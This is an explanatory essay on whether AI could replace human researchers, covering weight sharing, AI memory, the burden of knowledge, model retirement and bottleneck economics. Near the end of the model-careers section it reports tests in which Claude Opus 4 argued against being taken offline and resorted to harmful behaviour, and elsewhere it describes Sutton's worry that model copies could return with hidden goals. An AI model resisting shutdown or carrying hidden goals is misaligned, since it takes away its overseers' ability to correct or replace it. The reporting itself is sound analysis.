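The averaging in step 4 is simple arithmetic. Suppose three copies of a model all have a certain weight at 0.50. After looking at different data, the first copy needs a change of +0.04, the second −0.02 and the third +0.01. The average is +0.01, so all three move to 0.51 and are identical again. With *N* copies and changes Δ₁ to Δ*N*, each weight *w* becomes

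*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*N*) / *N*.

In the simplest kind of training, if the copies look at equal amounts of data and average their changes after every step, the result is exactly the change that one model would have made after looking at all the data. The copies finish much sooner than one model would, and AI companies already train large models this way. In a Queen's University lecture summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton compared the copies to a thousand students who each take a different course but all learn the content of all thousand.

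Hinton repeated the argument in a June 2026 interview. In an excerpt published as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Even if Huang is right, this matters little for most of the argument, because steps 3 and 4 describe how digital models already work and only the last step contains a forecast.

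*Mortal Computation* (2023) raises a more relevant challenge, arguing that AGI may need mortal computation. If so, the first machines to match people at everything will lose their knowledge when they die, as people do. Digital AI has advanced a long way since 2023 without meeting such a barrier, so there is currently little reason to expect one. It is also unclear whether this limit is fundamental even in people. Kleiner points out that mortal computation may just be ordinary computation whose details no outsider knows. In that case, someone who could measure every connection in a brain could copy what it knows. Hinton's argument requires only that nobody can do this at present, which is true.

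### How much faster is sharing weights than talking?

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 8 bits. Sending the whole model to another computer means moving 8 trillion bits.

People mostly share knowledge through language. Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured how fast speech carries information in 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). The researchers counted syllables per second and estimated how many bits each syllable carried, treating a syllable as more informative if it was harder to predict from the one before. Languages with less informative syllables were spoken faster, and speech in all 17 carried about 39 bits per second.

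At that rate, 8 trillion bits would take about 205 billion seconds, or 6,500 years of nonstop talking. If each weight counts for only one bit, as Hinton's rounder figure implies, it would still take about 800 years. A fast data-center link of 400 gigabits per second could move the whole model in 20 seconds, and an ordinary link of one gigabit per second would need a little over two hours. The slower link is about 26 million times as fast as speech, and the faster one about 10 billion times. This range probably explains why Hinton's comparisons vary so much. The abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol puts AI's advantage in sharing information at "millions of times", but at Queen's he said billions.

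But the size of a model's weights doesn't measure how much knowledge they contain. A newly created model with random weights takes just as long to send, although it contains none. Developers can often halve the file by rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits, and the model loses far less than half of its abilities. A very short message can also be extremely valuable to someone who knows enough to use it. Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture fitted in a tweet, and any mathematician who read it learned the answer to a famous question in a few minutes. So the 6,500 years it would take to dictate the file is not an estimate of how long it would take to teach someone what they need from it.

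### Why the copies have to match

Averaging also works only between copies of the same model. Two tiny image models might each have two internal units. In the first, unit A detects edges and unit B detects color. The second works equally well, but its training gave unit A the color and unit B the edges. Averaging their weights would produce two units that each do a bit of both jobs and neither properly. Large models have the same problem on a vast scale, so Claude and GPT-6 cannot combine their knowledge by averaging their weights. Models from different companies often differ in size and design as well, so their weights don't even pair up.

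Models that don't match have to share knowledge by teaching, much as people do. In **distillation**, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. This carries much more information than speech, because when the teacher predicts the next word, it can pass on a probability for each of about 32,000 possible continuations as well as the right answer. The small probabilities on wrong answers show which things are similar. Hinton's example is that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. The student still has to go through training to learn this information.

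Matching copies can also become hard to combine. The exact result above depends on averaging after every step. If the copies train separately for a long time, the average of two good models may be worse than either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised this problem in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that an AI might send out a copy to learn something very new, then find that the copy had changed too much to be "reincorporated into the original".

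Even when averaging works perfectly, it has a drawback for research. If one copy in a thousand finds something surprising, its change counts for only a thousandth of the average. That is sensible if the surprise was a fluke, but discoveries often start from a single odd result.

### Three kinds of AI memory

Hinton's argument is about weights, but AI systems also have two other kinds of memory. The **context window** holds the text a model is currently working on, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The model can use this text immediately, without changing its weights, but the window has limited length and its contents are lost when the session ends unless they are saved elsewhere. **Stored notes** are files or databases that an agent writes to and searches later. They can last indefinitely, but a note only helps if the agent finds it when it is needed.

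The weights hold by far the most knowledge, which is why a chatbot can answer questions about law, chemistry and Slovenian tax deadlines in the same conversation. But training a model on new material can damage what it already knows, a problem called **catastrophic forgetting**. All of a model's knowledge is stored in the same weights, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the new material only. Nothing in the basic procedure protects the old knowledge. People forget too, but learning Spanish does not usually make a chemist worse at chemistry.

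Large models still had this problem in 2025. *TFGN* (2026) cites tests in which six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost roughly 15–32% of their earlier abilities over sequences of four to six rounds of further training. These second-hand numbers deserve some caution, partly because the same tests reported damage to particular internal parts of the models, which outsiders cannot inspect in GPT-5.1 or Claude. *TFGN* also proposes changing the model's design to protect old knowledge. With this change, a model with 8 billion weights forgot almost nothing over three phases of further training. But the phases were fairly short and used a different kind of training, so the method has not yet been shown to prevent the forgetting seen in the larger models.

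Developers can limit this forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by retraining from the beginning, which is very expensive. They can also return to an earlier version because the old weights still exist, whereas a person has no backup of what they have forgotten. But if one version contains the old knowledge and another contains the new, the company still has no single model with both.

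Partly for this reason, companies usually fix a model's weights before they release it. Copies of the model can then work in thousands of laboratories at once without learning anything from each other through their weights. The developer can collect some of what the copies encounter and train a later model on it. Until then, whatever a copy learns has to go into its context window or its notes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving leading models sequences of tasks in which earlier experience should help with later ones. Its measure separates what a system learned during the test from what it could already do. The systems often read too much into whatever they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than simply leaving the earlier experience in the context window. A likely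 explanation is that a memory system has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. That choice takes judgment, which is also where AI systems acting as researchers did worst in the experiments on whole projects.

Many other memory tests are too easy to settle the question. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they often give a model a ready-made history and ask questions about it. A model can do well by looking things up, without getting better at its work. To show learning, a test has to give feedback and check that the feedback improves later performance. The paper also warns that agents can store their own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, one agent ruled out a whole approach after a few failed tries. If it had saved that conclusion as a note, the note could have discouraged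 every later agent that read it from trying the approach.

The direct sharing Hinton describes therefore applies to training, and much less to AI in use. Released models mainly share what they learn by writing it down, as human scientists do. They read much faster than people and don't lose messages, which is a real advantage but hardly a several-billion-fold one.

### Libraries and institutions

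Human knowledge does not depend on any single brain, although Hinton compares a digital model with one. Euclid's proofs have survived for more than two thousand years after his death. Universities, companies and professions also preserve methods that no single member fully knows. Most of the knowledge in language models came from this collective memory, because their training data is largely text that people wrote.

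Much of this inheritance was never written down. Patel gave an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could work them all out alone. Young hunters imitate their elders, sometimes improve a step, and pass the whole method on. Sutton agreed, but thought this kind of learning was a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

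Writing is also more exact than either brains or weights. Hinton emphasizes that both rebuild a plausible version of events from connection strengths rather than looking up a stored record. His example is John Dean, who testified under oath about White House meetings during the Watergate scandal without knowing that tapes existed. Dean was trying to tell the truth, but he described meetings that had never happened. A chatbot that invents a reference makes a similar mistake, and people and chatbots can both avoid such mistakes by checking a document.

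So step 2 of Hinton's argument is too strong if it means that human knowledge dies with its owner. It is easier to defend the claim that people pass on knowledge slowly. Libraries preserve knowledge, but each generation has to learn it again, which takes up a large part of a researcher's life. Sutton likewise said that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but with digital intelligence "you could hope to do it once" and copy the result. AI can also use the libraries. Human institutions give people a durable shared memory, but it may not be as good as one that new workers receive complete on their first day.

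### Corruption and shared mistakes

Sutton thinks fast sharing will also bring a danger. An AI could become more and more powerful by sending out copies to learn and absorbing what they bring back, but what they bring back might contain viruses or hidden goals. "You can lose your mind this way", he told Patel. For example, a copy sent to study Indonesia could return with knowledge of Indonesia and a change that the original would never have accepted.

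The slowness of speech gives people some protection against this. Someone who hears a new claim can ask for reasons and reject it, whereas weight changes arrive as a long list of numbers without reasons. Engineers can test a merged model and go back to the old one if they find a problem, but they will only find the kinds of problems they test for. Sutton was speculating about future systems and offered no experiment. Still, his point suggests that careful AI developers will not share everything as fast as their cables allow, and will give up some of the billionfold advantage to check what they share.

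Identical copies also share their errors. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a paper. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. If they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, they will all miss it 20% of the time, and nine of the reviews add nothing. Real cases fall between these extremes. Copies can give different answers if they start from different instructions or data, and human reviewers often went to the same universities and read the same textbooks. But using different models may help less than hoped, since Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same failures with another company's model.

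### Would better memory be enough?

Better memory alone would not make human researchers unnecessary, even in the narrow sense of not being needed to produce the output. Claude Fable 5 failed Epoch AI's test even when given the human paper, because it lacked the skill to make the method work, and no amount of memory would have given it that skill.

Memory also cannot contain what nobody has yet observed. Sutton argued that the world is too big for training to cover everything in advance, and that people become useful in a job by getting to know their particular part of it. After one of Hinton's lectures, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel told him that she did not have to be smarter than he was to be worth talking to and only needed "some knowledge that you don't have", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. The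 same could be true of people who work with a superintelligence, at least until it can learn what they know on its own.

The premise would matter much more if developers found a way for models to keep learning after release. A model used in thousands of laboratories could then learn from every experiment, including the failures that scientists rarely publish, and every copy would have the results by the next morning. No human institution has ever been able to do this. The model would still need good judgment about what to try next, but it would have far more experience to learn it from.

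## Do short human lives hold research back?

According to the lifespan premise, long training and short lives put human researchers at a permanent disadvantage to AI. There is good evidence that these limits hold people back, but AI's advantage is less straightforward because companies usually retire their models within a few years.

### The burden of knowledge

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) noted that "one must first climb up their backs", and argued that research gets harder for each generation because there is more to learn first.

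Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for research, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones illustrates the second response with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

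Jones's model represents the knowledge behind a type of product, such as airplanes or drugs, as a circle. Each inventor learns a share *b* of the circle, down to the frontier at depth *D*, so the amount to learn is *b* × *D*. An invention needs a team that covers the whole circle, which takes 1/*b* people, rounded up. If each inventor covers a third of the circle, a team needs three people. If the depth then doubles and new inventors respond by learning 50% more than their predecessors, each one's share falls to 1/3 × 1.5/2 = 1/4, and the team needs four people. Jones points out that it is hard to explain why inventors would study more yet know a smaller part of their field unless the frontier is moving away, since more education would otherwise make people broader.

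The model could also explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the 20th century, although the number of researchers rose enormously. Each researcher contributed less, and the extra researchers only made up the difference. In the model, the long-run growth rate is proportional to population growth. AI could therefore matter a great deal even if each system were no better than a human researcher, because developers can add copies much faster than the population grows.

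### What has changed since 1975

Jones tested the argument on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He found the ages of about 55,000 inventors on a website that compiled public records and added data on Nobel Prize winners from his earlier work.

| Measure | Trend |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33, a rise of 35% |
| Age at first patent | Up about 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% per decade |
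| Nobel winners' age at highest degree | Up about 4 years per century |
| Nobel winners' age at their great achievement | Up about 6 years per century |

Jones also found that in fields where patents built on a larger tree of earlier patents, teams were bigger and solo inventors changed field less often. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. His explanation is that people avoid fields that would require extra years of study for the same reward, so those who enter a field with more to learn specialize more instead of studying longer.

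The age trend is the weakest of these results. The age data cover only 7.5% of US inventors, and nearly all of those inventors had at some point applied for a patent without an employer already owning the rights. People may also start later for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a shortage of permanent jobs.

More recent data support the trend towards larger teams better than the trend towards specialization. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, analyzed 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37% and papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics. The range of topics that established researchers had worked on did not clearly change, though the estimated change was a slight increase. Teams can apparently grow without their members specializing more, perhaps because projects have become larger.

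### How much time does a researcher lose?

A researcher who reaches the frontier at 28 and retires at 65 has 37 productive years. One who reaches it at 33 has 32, or about 14% fewer. At the rate Jones measured, the starting age would take about 75 years to rise by five years, and retiring at 70 would make up the difference.

The possible gain from faster learning is also limited. A researcher who reached the frontier at 18 would have 47 productive years, only 27% more than one who reached it at 28. So the years spent in training cannot explain why AI would leave people far behind. Narrow expertise probably holds research back more, because a person who knows only one part of a field may never notice that it solves a problem in another.

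### Does AI remove the burden or only lighten it?

Jones observed that people can easily hand over machines and buildings, but not what they know. Copies of an AI model avoid this problem because they do not have to repeat its training.

However, part of the burden comes from keeping up with colleagues. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community of *N* researchers in which each action either advances the frontier or brings someone up to date. For every *N* actions the community takes, the frontier advances about √(2*N*/π) steps. That is about 8 steps for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000, so a community a hundred times as large advances only ten times as fast. Catching up takes 92% of actions in the small community and more than 99% in the large one. The same could be true of many AI agents with fixed weights, because they also have to read each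 other's results. They read much faster than people, but there could be far more of them.

People still have to understand enough to judge what AI gives them. An AI system can save time by finding the relevant papers and explaining an unfamiliar method. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns of what the researchers Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett call illusions of understanding. When people struggle with a difficult paper, they find out what they don't know, and a smooth summary removes that signal.

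Jones saw two possible escapes from the burden of knowledge. Technological opportunities could grow fast enough to make up for it, or a scientific revolution could simplify what people have to learn. He added that better education might help, although physiology probably limits how fast people can learn. AI could contribute to any of these, but some of its results have added to what people have to learn, such as the Riemann proof, which nobody is likely to read in full.

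Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, developed an economic model in which AI's help can backfire. AI first condenses the stock of existing knowledge into a smaller amount of refined knowledge, *x*, and human brains then combine parts of it into new ideas. People with too little refined knowledge have nothing much to combine, while those with too much are overwhelmed. Each researcher's productivity is

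*f*(*x*) = *F*₀ exp(*a* ln(*x*/*x*₀) − *b* [ln(*x*/*x*₀)]²).

Here *F*₀ sets the scale and *x*₀ is a reference amount of knowledge. *a* measures how much researchers gain from having more knowledge to draw on, and *b* measures how much the burden slows them down. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, productivity is *F*₀ at *x*₀, peaks at 2.7*F*₀ when knowledge reaches 2.7*x*₀, and falls back to *F*₀ at 7.4*x*₀.

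When refined knowledge is very scarce, faster AI progress ends up increasing it, which helps researchers. When there is more than they can handle, faster progress reduces it, which also helps. In the middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", faster progress reduces refined knowledge even though researchers would benefit from more, because AI filters out things that would have been useful later. For example, engineers designed groove patterns for space shuttle runways that later made highways safer. An AI tool that selected only road research might have left out the runway research.

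Mi and colleagues write that faster AI slows innovation in this range, but in their equations it only makes each researcher achieve less. Technology still grows faster in the long run because a larger share of people work in research. They also did not fit the model to data, so we can't tell from it whether any real field is in the trap. And the model makes people necessary by definition, because it assumes that only human brains create new ideas. That assumption is already hard to defend in mathematics.

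### Have research teams started to shrink?

AI could make research teams smaller by doing much of what collaborators used to do, but it could also make them larger, because cheaper work lets a laboratory take on more of it. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) combined these two effects in a model in which a human leader directs work done by people and AI. In the model, team size can rise and then fall, but it changes direction at most once. Fourie's benchmark case assumes that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the team grows until AI does about 93% of those tasks, then shrinks.

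Fourie then looked for a response to AI in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 research leaders. He treated leaders who had worked mainly with theory, software or existing data as more exposed to AI than those who had worked in laboratories, clinics or the field. He found no detectable effect of this exposure on the number of authors per paper through December 2025. Nee and colleagues also found no systematic break in their trends after 2022, and no clear difference between subfields that had used AI more and those that had used it less.

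These results come too early to show that AI leaves teams unchanged. Fourie cites a survey from early 2026 in which only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and most of the increase had begun in late December 2025. Teams form well before their papers appear, so he expects no visible response before the second half of 2026. His estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

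Fourie forecasts that teams in number theory and theoretical computer science will stop growing after 2027 or 2028 if researchers hand over nearly all suitable tasks to AI. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, the chance that team size peaks is only about one half. Even if it does peak, each team keeps its leader, because Fourie assumes that research needs human judgment. But junior researchers might lose the work that would have taught them that judgment.

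### AI models have short careers too

A model's weights last only as long as someone keeps a copy. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. So preservation is one company's policy, and the commitment doesn't extend past that company's closure.

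A stored model also does no research unless its owner pays for the hardware and electricity to run it. Anthropic says it has to retire old models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. It released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. A human researcher who starts at 28 has a career about twenty times as long.

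However, a model's retirement doesn't have to be final. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use that model, and researchers can apply for access. The company has made no such promise for its other models, but as long as it has the weights it can bring any of them back, which is impossible with a scientist who has died.

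AI's main advantage here is that a model can be replaced quickly. A retiring scientist's successor needs more than twenty years of education, whereas a developer has usually trained a better model by the time it retires the old one, and can put thousands of copies to work on the same day.

### Does science need its old researchers to leave?

One reply to the lifespan premise is that communities continue research after individual members die. But Jones's work suggests that these communities have kept up their pace only by recruiting more and more people.

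A stronger reply is that science benefits when people leave. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive.

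After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase grew over the following years and came mainly from people who had worked in other fields. These newcomers drew on different literature and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, who did not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

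Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying this finding to fields with very different structures, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. The comparison also leaves out the papers the dead scientists would have written, so it cannot show that their fields were better off overall. If outsiders only need a leader to step aside, retirement or a change of subject might have the same effect as death.

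Evidence on aging in general is more contested. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui and colleagues that followed 12.5 million scientists. Over their careers, the scientists became better at combining existing ideas but less likely to write "disruptive" papers, which replace older work. The papers they cited also got older, by about one month for each year of their careers. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers, told Pittwire (2026), "Aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently."

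Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to how Cui and colleagues identified disruptive papers. The index they used is positive when more later papers cite a paper without its sources than cite both, so a paper can score as disruptive if two later papers cite it alone and one cites both. By this measure, Iraq and Nigeria have the most disruptive science in the world. Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement for US academics in 1994 slowed the renewal of ideas. But Larrègue and Gingras point out that the effect on the age of cited papers was statistically significant in only two years, and amounted to a few months.

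*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* avoids this objection because it identifies new ideas from the words in biomedical papers rather than from citations. It found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The teams most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, so simply removing older scientists would be a mistake. Age may not be the main cause. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists who repeatedly moved into new fields could stay innovative throughout their careers, though they published fewer papers and are becoming rarer.

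Research by AI also has turnover, because developers keep replacing their models. It is less clear whether this brings in new ideas. A new model learns largely from existing papers, and if most laboratories use copies of the same model, few outsiders may be left to challenge it. Turnover also depends on developers being able to replace a model when they want to. Anthropic describes tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and resorted to harmful behavior when it had no other way to prevent this.

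## What could keep human researchers necessary?

Research would still need people if it required anything that only they could supply, even if AI learned faster than people, shared everything it learned and never had to retire. The substitution premise is that no such thing will remain. A single exception would refute the premise, although it might keep only a few people in work.

### How much can one slow step matter?

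Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a month each. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project still takes one month, so research speeds up only tenfold. If AI made those nine steps a hundred times faster instead, the project would take 1.09 months, so improving AI further at steps it already does well achieves very little. If a project has 100 equal steps and AI makes 99 of them instantaneous, the speed-up is a hundredfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and the slow step that remains is a **bottleneck**.

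Real laboratories can respond by moving money and people to whatever is holding them up. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that allows for this. In the model, machines perform a share *γ* of the research tasks. Their cost advantage, *C*, is how many times more of a task a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on *θ*. If *θ* is 1, a laboratory's progress depends on the ordinary average of what it achieves at each task, so strong results at one task make up for weak ones at another. If *θ* is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which the lowest values dominate. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities". The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity, for example, is only 2.

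If the laboratory spends a fixed budget in the best possible way, its research advances faster than research done entirely by people by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*γ*/*C*^*b* + 1 − *γ*)^(1/*b*), where *b* = *θ*/(*θ* − 1).

With *θ* = −1, this becomes *S* = 1 / (*γ*/√*C* + 1 − *γ*)², which gives the following speed-ups:

| Share of tasks machines do | 10 times the output per dollar | 100 times | Free |
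|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Free machines that do 90% of the tasks speed research up a hundredfold here, compared with only tenfold for the project with ten steps. The difference arises because a laboratory that no longer pays for nine of its ten tasks can spend ten times as much on the tenth. But if the tenth task is waiting for mice to grow old, extra money doesn't help, and the speedup is only tenfold.

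Jones thinks −1 is a realistic value for *θ*. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. They compared teams of people, so applying the result to machines is an extrapolation, though history offers some support for it. In his talk, Jones pointed out that a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ times as many calculations as it did fifty years ago, while productivity in the whole economy has only tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously sped up.

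Such examples are less reassuring for human researchers than they may seem, because AI keeps taking on new tasks. A telescope greatly improves observation but never takes on an astronomer's other tasks. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With *θ* = −1 and machines already accounting for a third of the budget, research can't speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of the tasks that people do now. His model takes *γ* as an input and assumes that people do whatever machines don't, so it cannot predict whether AI will reach that point or go on to take over the rest.

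### Slow steps and human steps

A bottleneck can slow research without creating work for people. An AI system studying a tumor must wait for it to grow, just as a human scientist must, and neither can analyze data that nobody has collected. Such physical bottlenecks reduce AI's speed advantage, but they would cause the same delays if machines ran the whole laboratory, so they do not by themselves keep people necessary. Scarce compute is a partial exception, because a laboratory might leave some tasks to people and use its computers for more valuable work. This comparison between uses of compute is also central to the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI. People would be worth hiring for those tasks only while compute stayed expensive enough.

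Other steps may need a person however fast everything else becomes, mainly judgment, setting goals, consent and accountability. Judgment is an ability, so AI might acquire it. But consent to join a trial has to come from the patient or someone entitled to act for them, and better AI doesn't change that. Accountability also needs a person if the law requires someone named who can lose a license or go to prison. Setting goals is less clear. AI can suggest goals and could also choose them, but if research is supposed to serve people, somebody has to find out what they want.

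But these needs, like the need for trial volunteers, may not keep any *researchers* employed. A health minister can decide that dementia research deserves more money without knowing how to do it.

### What slows biomedical research?

Biomedical research has many physical and human steps. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3-fold or very large, above 10-fold for physical tasks and 50-fold for cognitive ones. They therefore considered two scenarios, one in which current AI doubles the speed of everything and one in which a future system does cognitive work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

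They applied these factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking, analysis and writing and 12 months of experiments. Three of the experimental months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. With the future system, the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

This is ten times as fast, and waiting makes up 83% of the remaining time. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut the total to three months. If AI speeds up only the cognitive work, the project still takes about a year.

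The large factors are probably too optimistic for whole projects, because many come from narrow tasks under good conditions, and some come from companies describing their own products. But Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed that scientists would keep using today's methods. If simulations could replace some animal experiments, the three months would shrink.

They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to consider the future system's speed-ups for projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who rated experiment design thought the speed-up was too high, as did seven of eight for running experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. The researchers found the speed-ups for paperwork more believable, with four of seven rating the one for ethics approval plausible and four of eight the one for preparing manuscripts.

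All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, with four calling it major and two crucial. Most rated human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit. The question was about delay, so a low rating doesn't mean that human direction is unnecessary. A decision that takes an afternoon hardly slows a six-year project, even if the project cannot start without it.

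People can also slow research down without being needed for it. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for busy people. AI systems reviewing each other's work would not have to wait, so the delay is not evidence that reviewers must be human. The same may be true of absorbing new tools, the limit that most worried the eight researchers.

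### Is judgment a separate ingredient?

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) make the most direct economic case for keeping people in research. They distinguish prediction, which AI does well when it has plenty of data, from judgment, the ability to work out the practical and moral significance of how things are or might be. Judgment includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and seeing analogies. They expect judgment to matter most where data are sparse, such as at the edge of a field.

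In their model, knowledge grows at the rate

*Ȧ* = *ω* × *A* × *S*,

where *A* is existing knowledge, *S* is the number of scientists and *ω* is their productivity. Productivity is itself the product of four numbers, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling any one of the four doubles the output. That makes the bottlenecks weaker than in Jones's model with *θ* = −1, where improving one stage brings less and less. But if any of the four is zero, nothing comes out.

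Output is also zero without scientists, because *S* multiplies everything else. The model therefore assumes that science needs people and cannot test whether it does. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They assume that judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually have it. Their argument is consistent with the poor judgment behind the two AI-written papers that experts rejected, but it doesn't identify anything that would stop AI from improving.

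### Could AI research accelerate despite bottlenecks?

AI research has no tumors or mice to wait for, so if bottlenecks are weak anywhere, they should be weak there. It is also where an intelligence explosion would have to start. The usual model, set out by Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

*Ȧ* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *Ȧ* is how fast it improves. *L* is research labor and *δ* is how productive that labor is. *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the labor on a fixed stock of computers, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers when the software is twice as efficient. The exponent on *A* then becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth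 speeds up by itself, and in the equation *A* reaches infinity at a definite date.

Nobody expects a literal infinity, and Ord shows that even approaching one is harder than the equation suggests. If each generation of AI takes a month to build, a year allows only twelve generations, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite one. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can head for infinity only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Any step with a minimum duration, such as a training run, prevents that. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that research may not split up well enough for a huge number of AI researchers to work on it at once.

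Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones, is best known in this dispute for the idea of **weak links**. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that the economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest links. They assume tighter bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones does, equivalent to *θ* ≈ −2.3. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

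Jones and Tonetti then let machines take over more tasks each year, including the production of ideas. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060, but only if no essential task still needs people. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve. The historical estimates are less reliable than the model, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic".

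In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

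Economists and AI optimists both accept that weak links matter, although *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their wider disagreement largely to weak links. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines take over the last of them. The two sides make different assumptions about how fast the number of tasks that need people will shrink, and whether it will ever reach zero. Jones and Tonetti base their slow scenario on seventy years of tractors, typewriters and software, while Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from recent AI. Recent AI is probably the better guide to how quickly AI research will be automated, but the longer history may be the better guide for hospitals and building sites.

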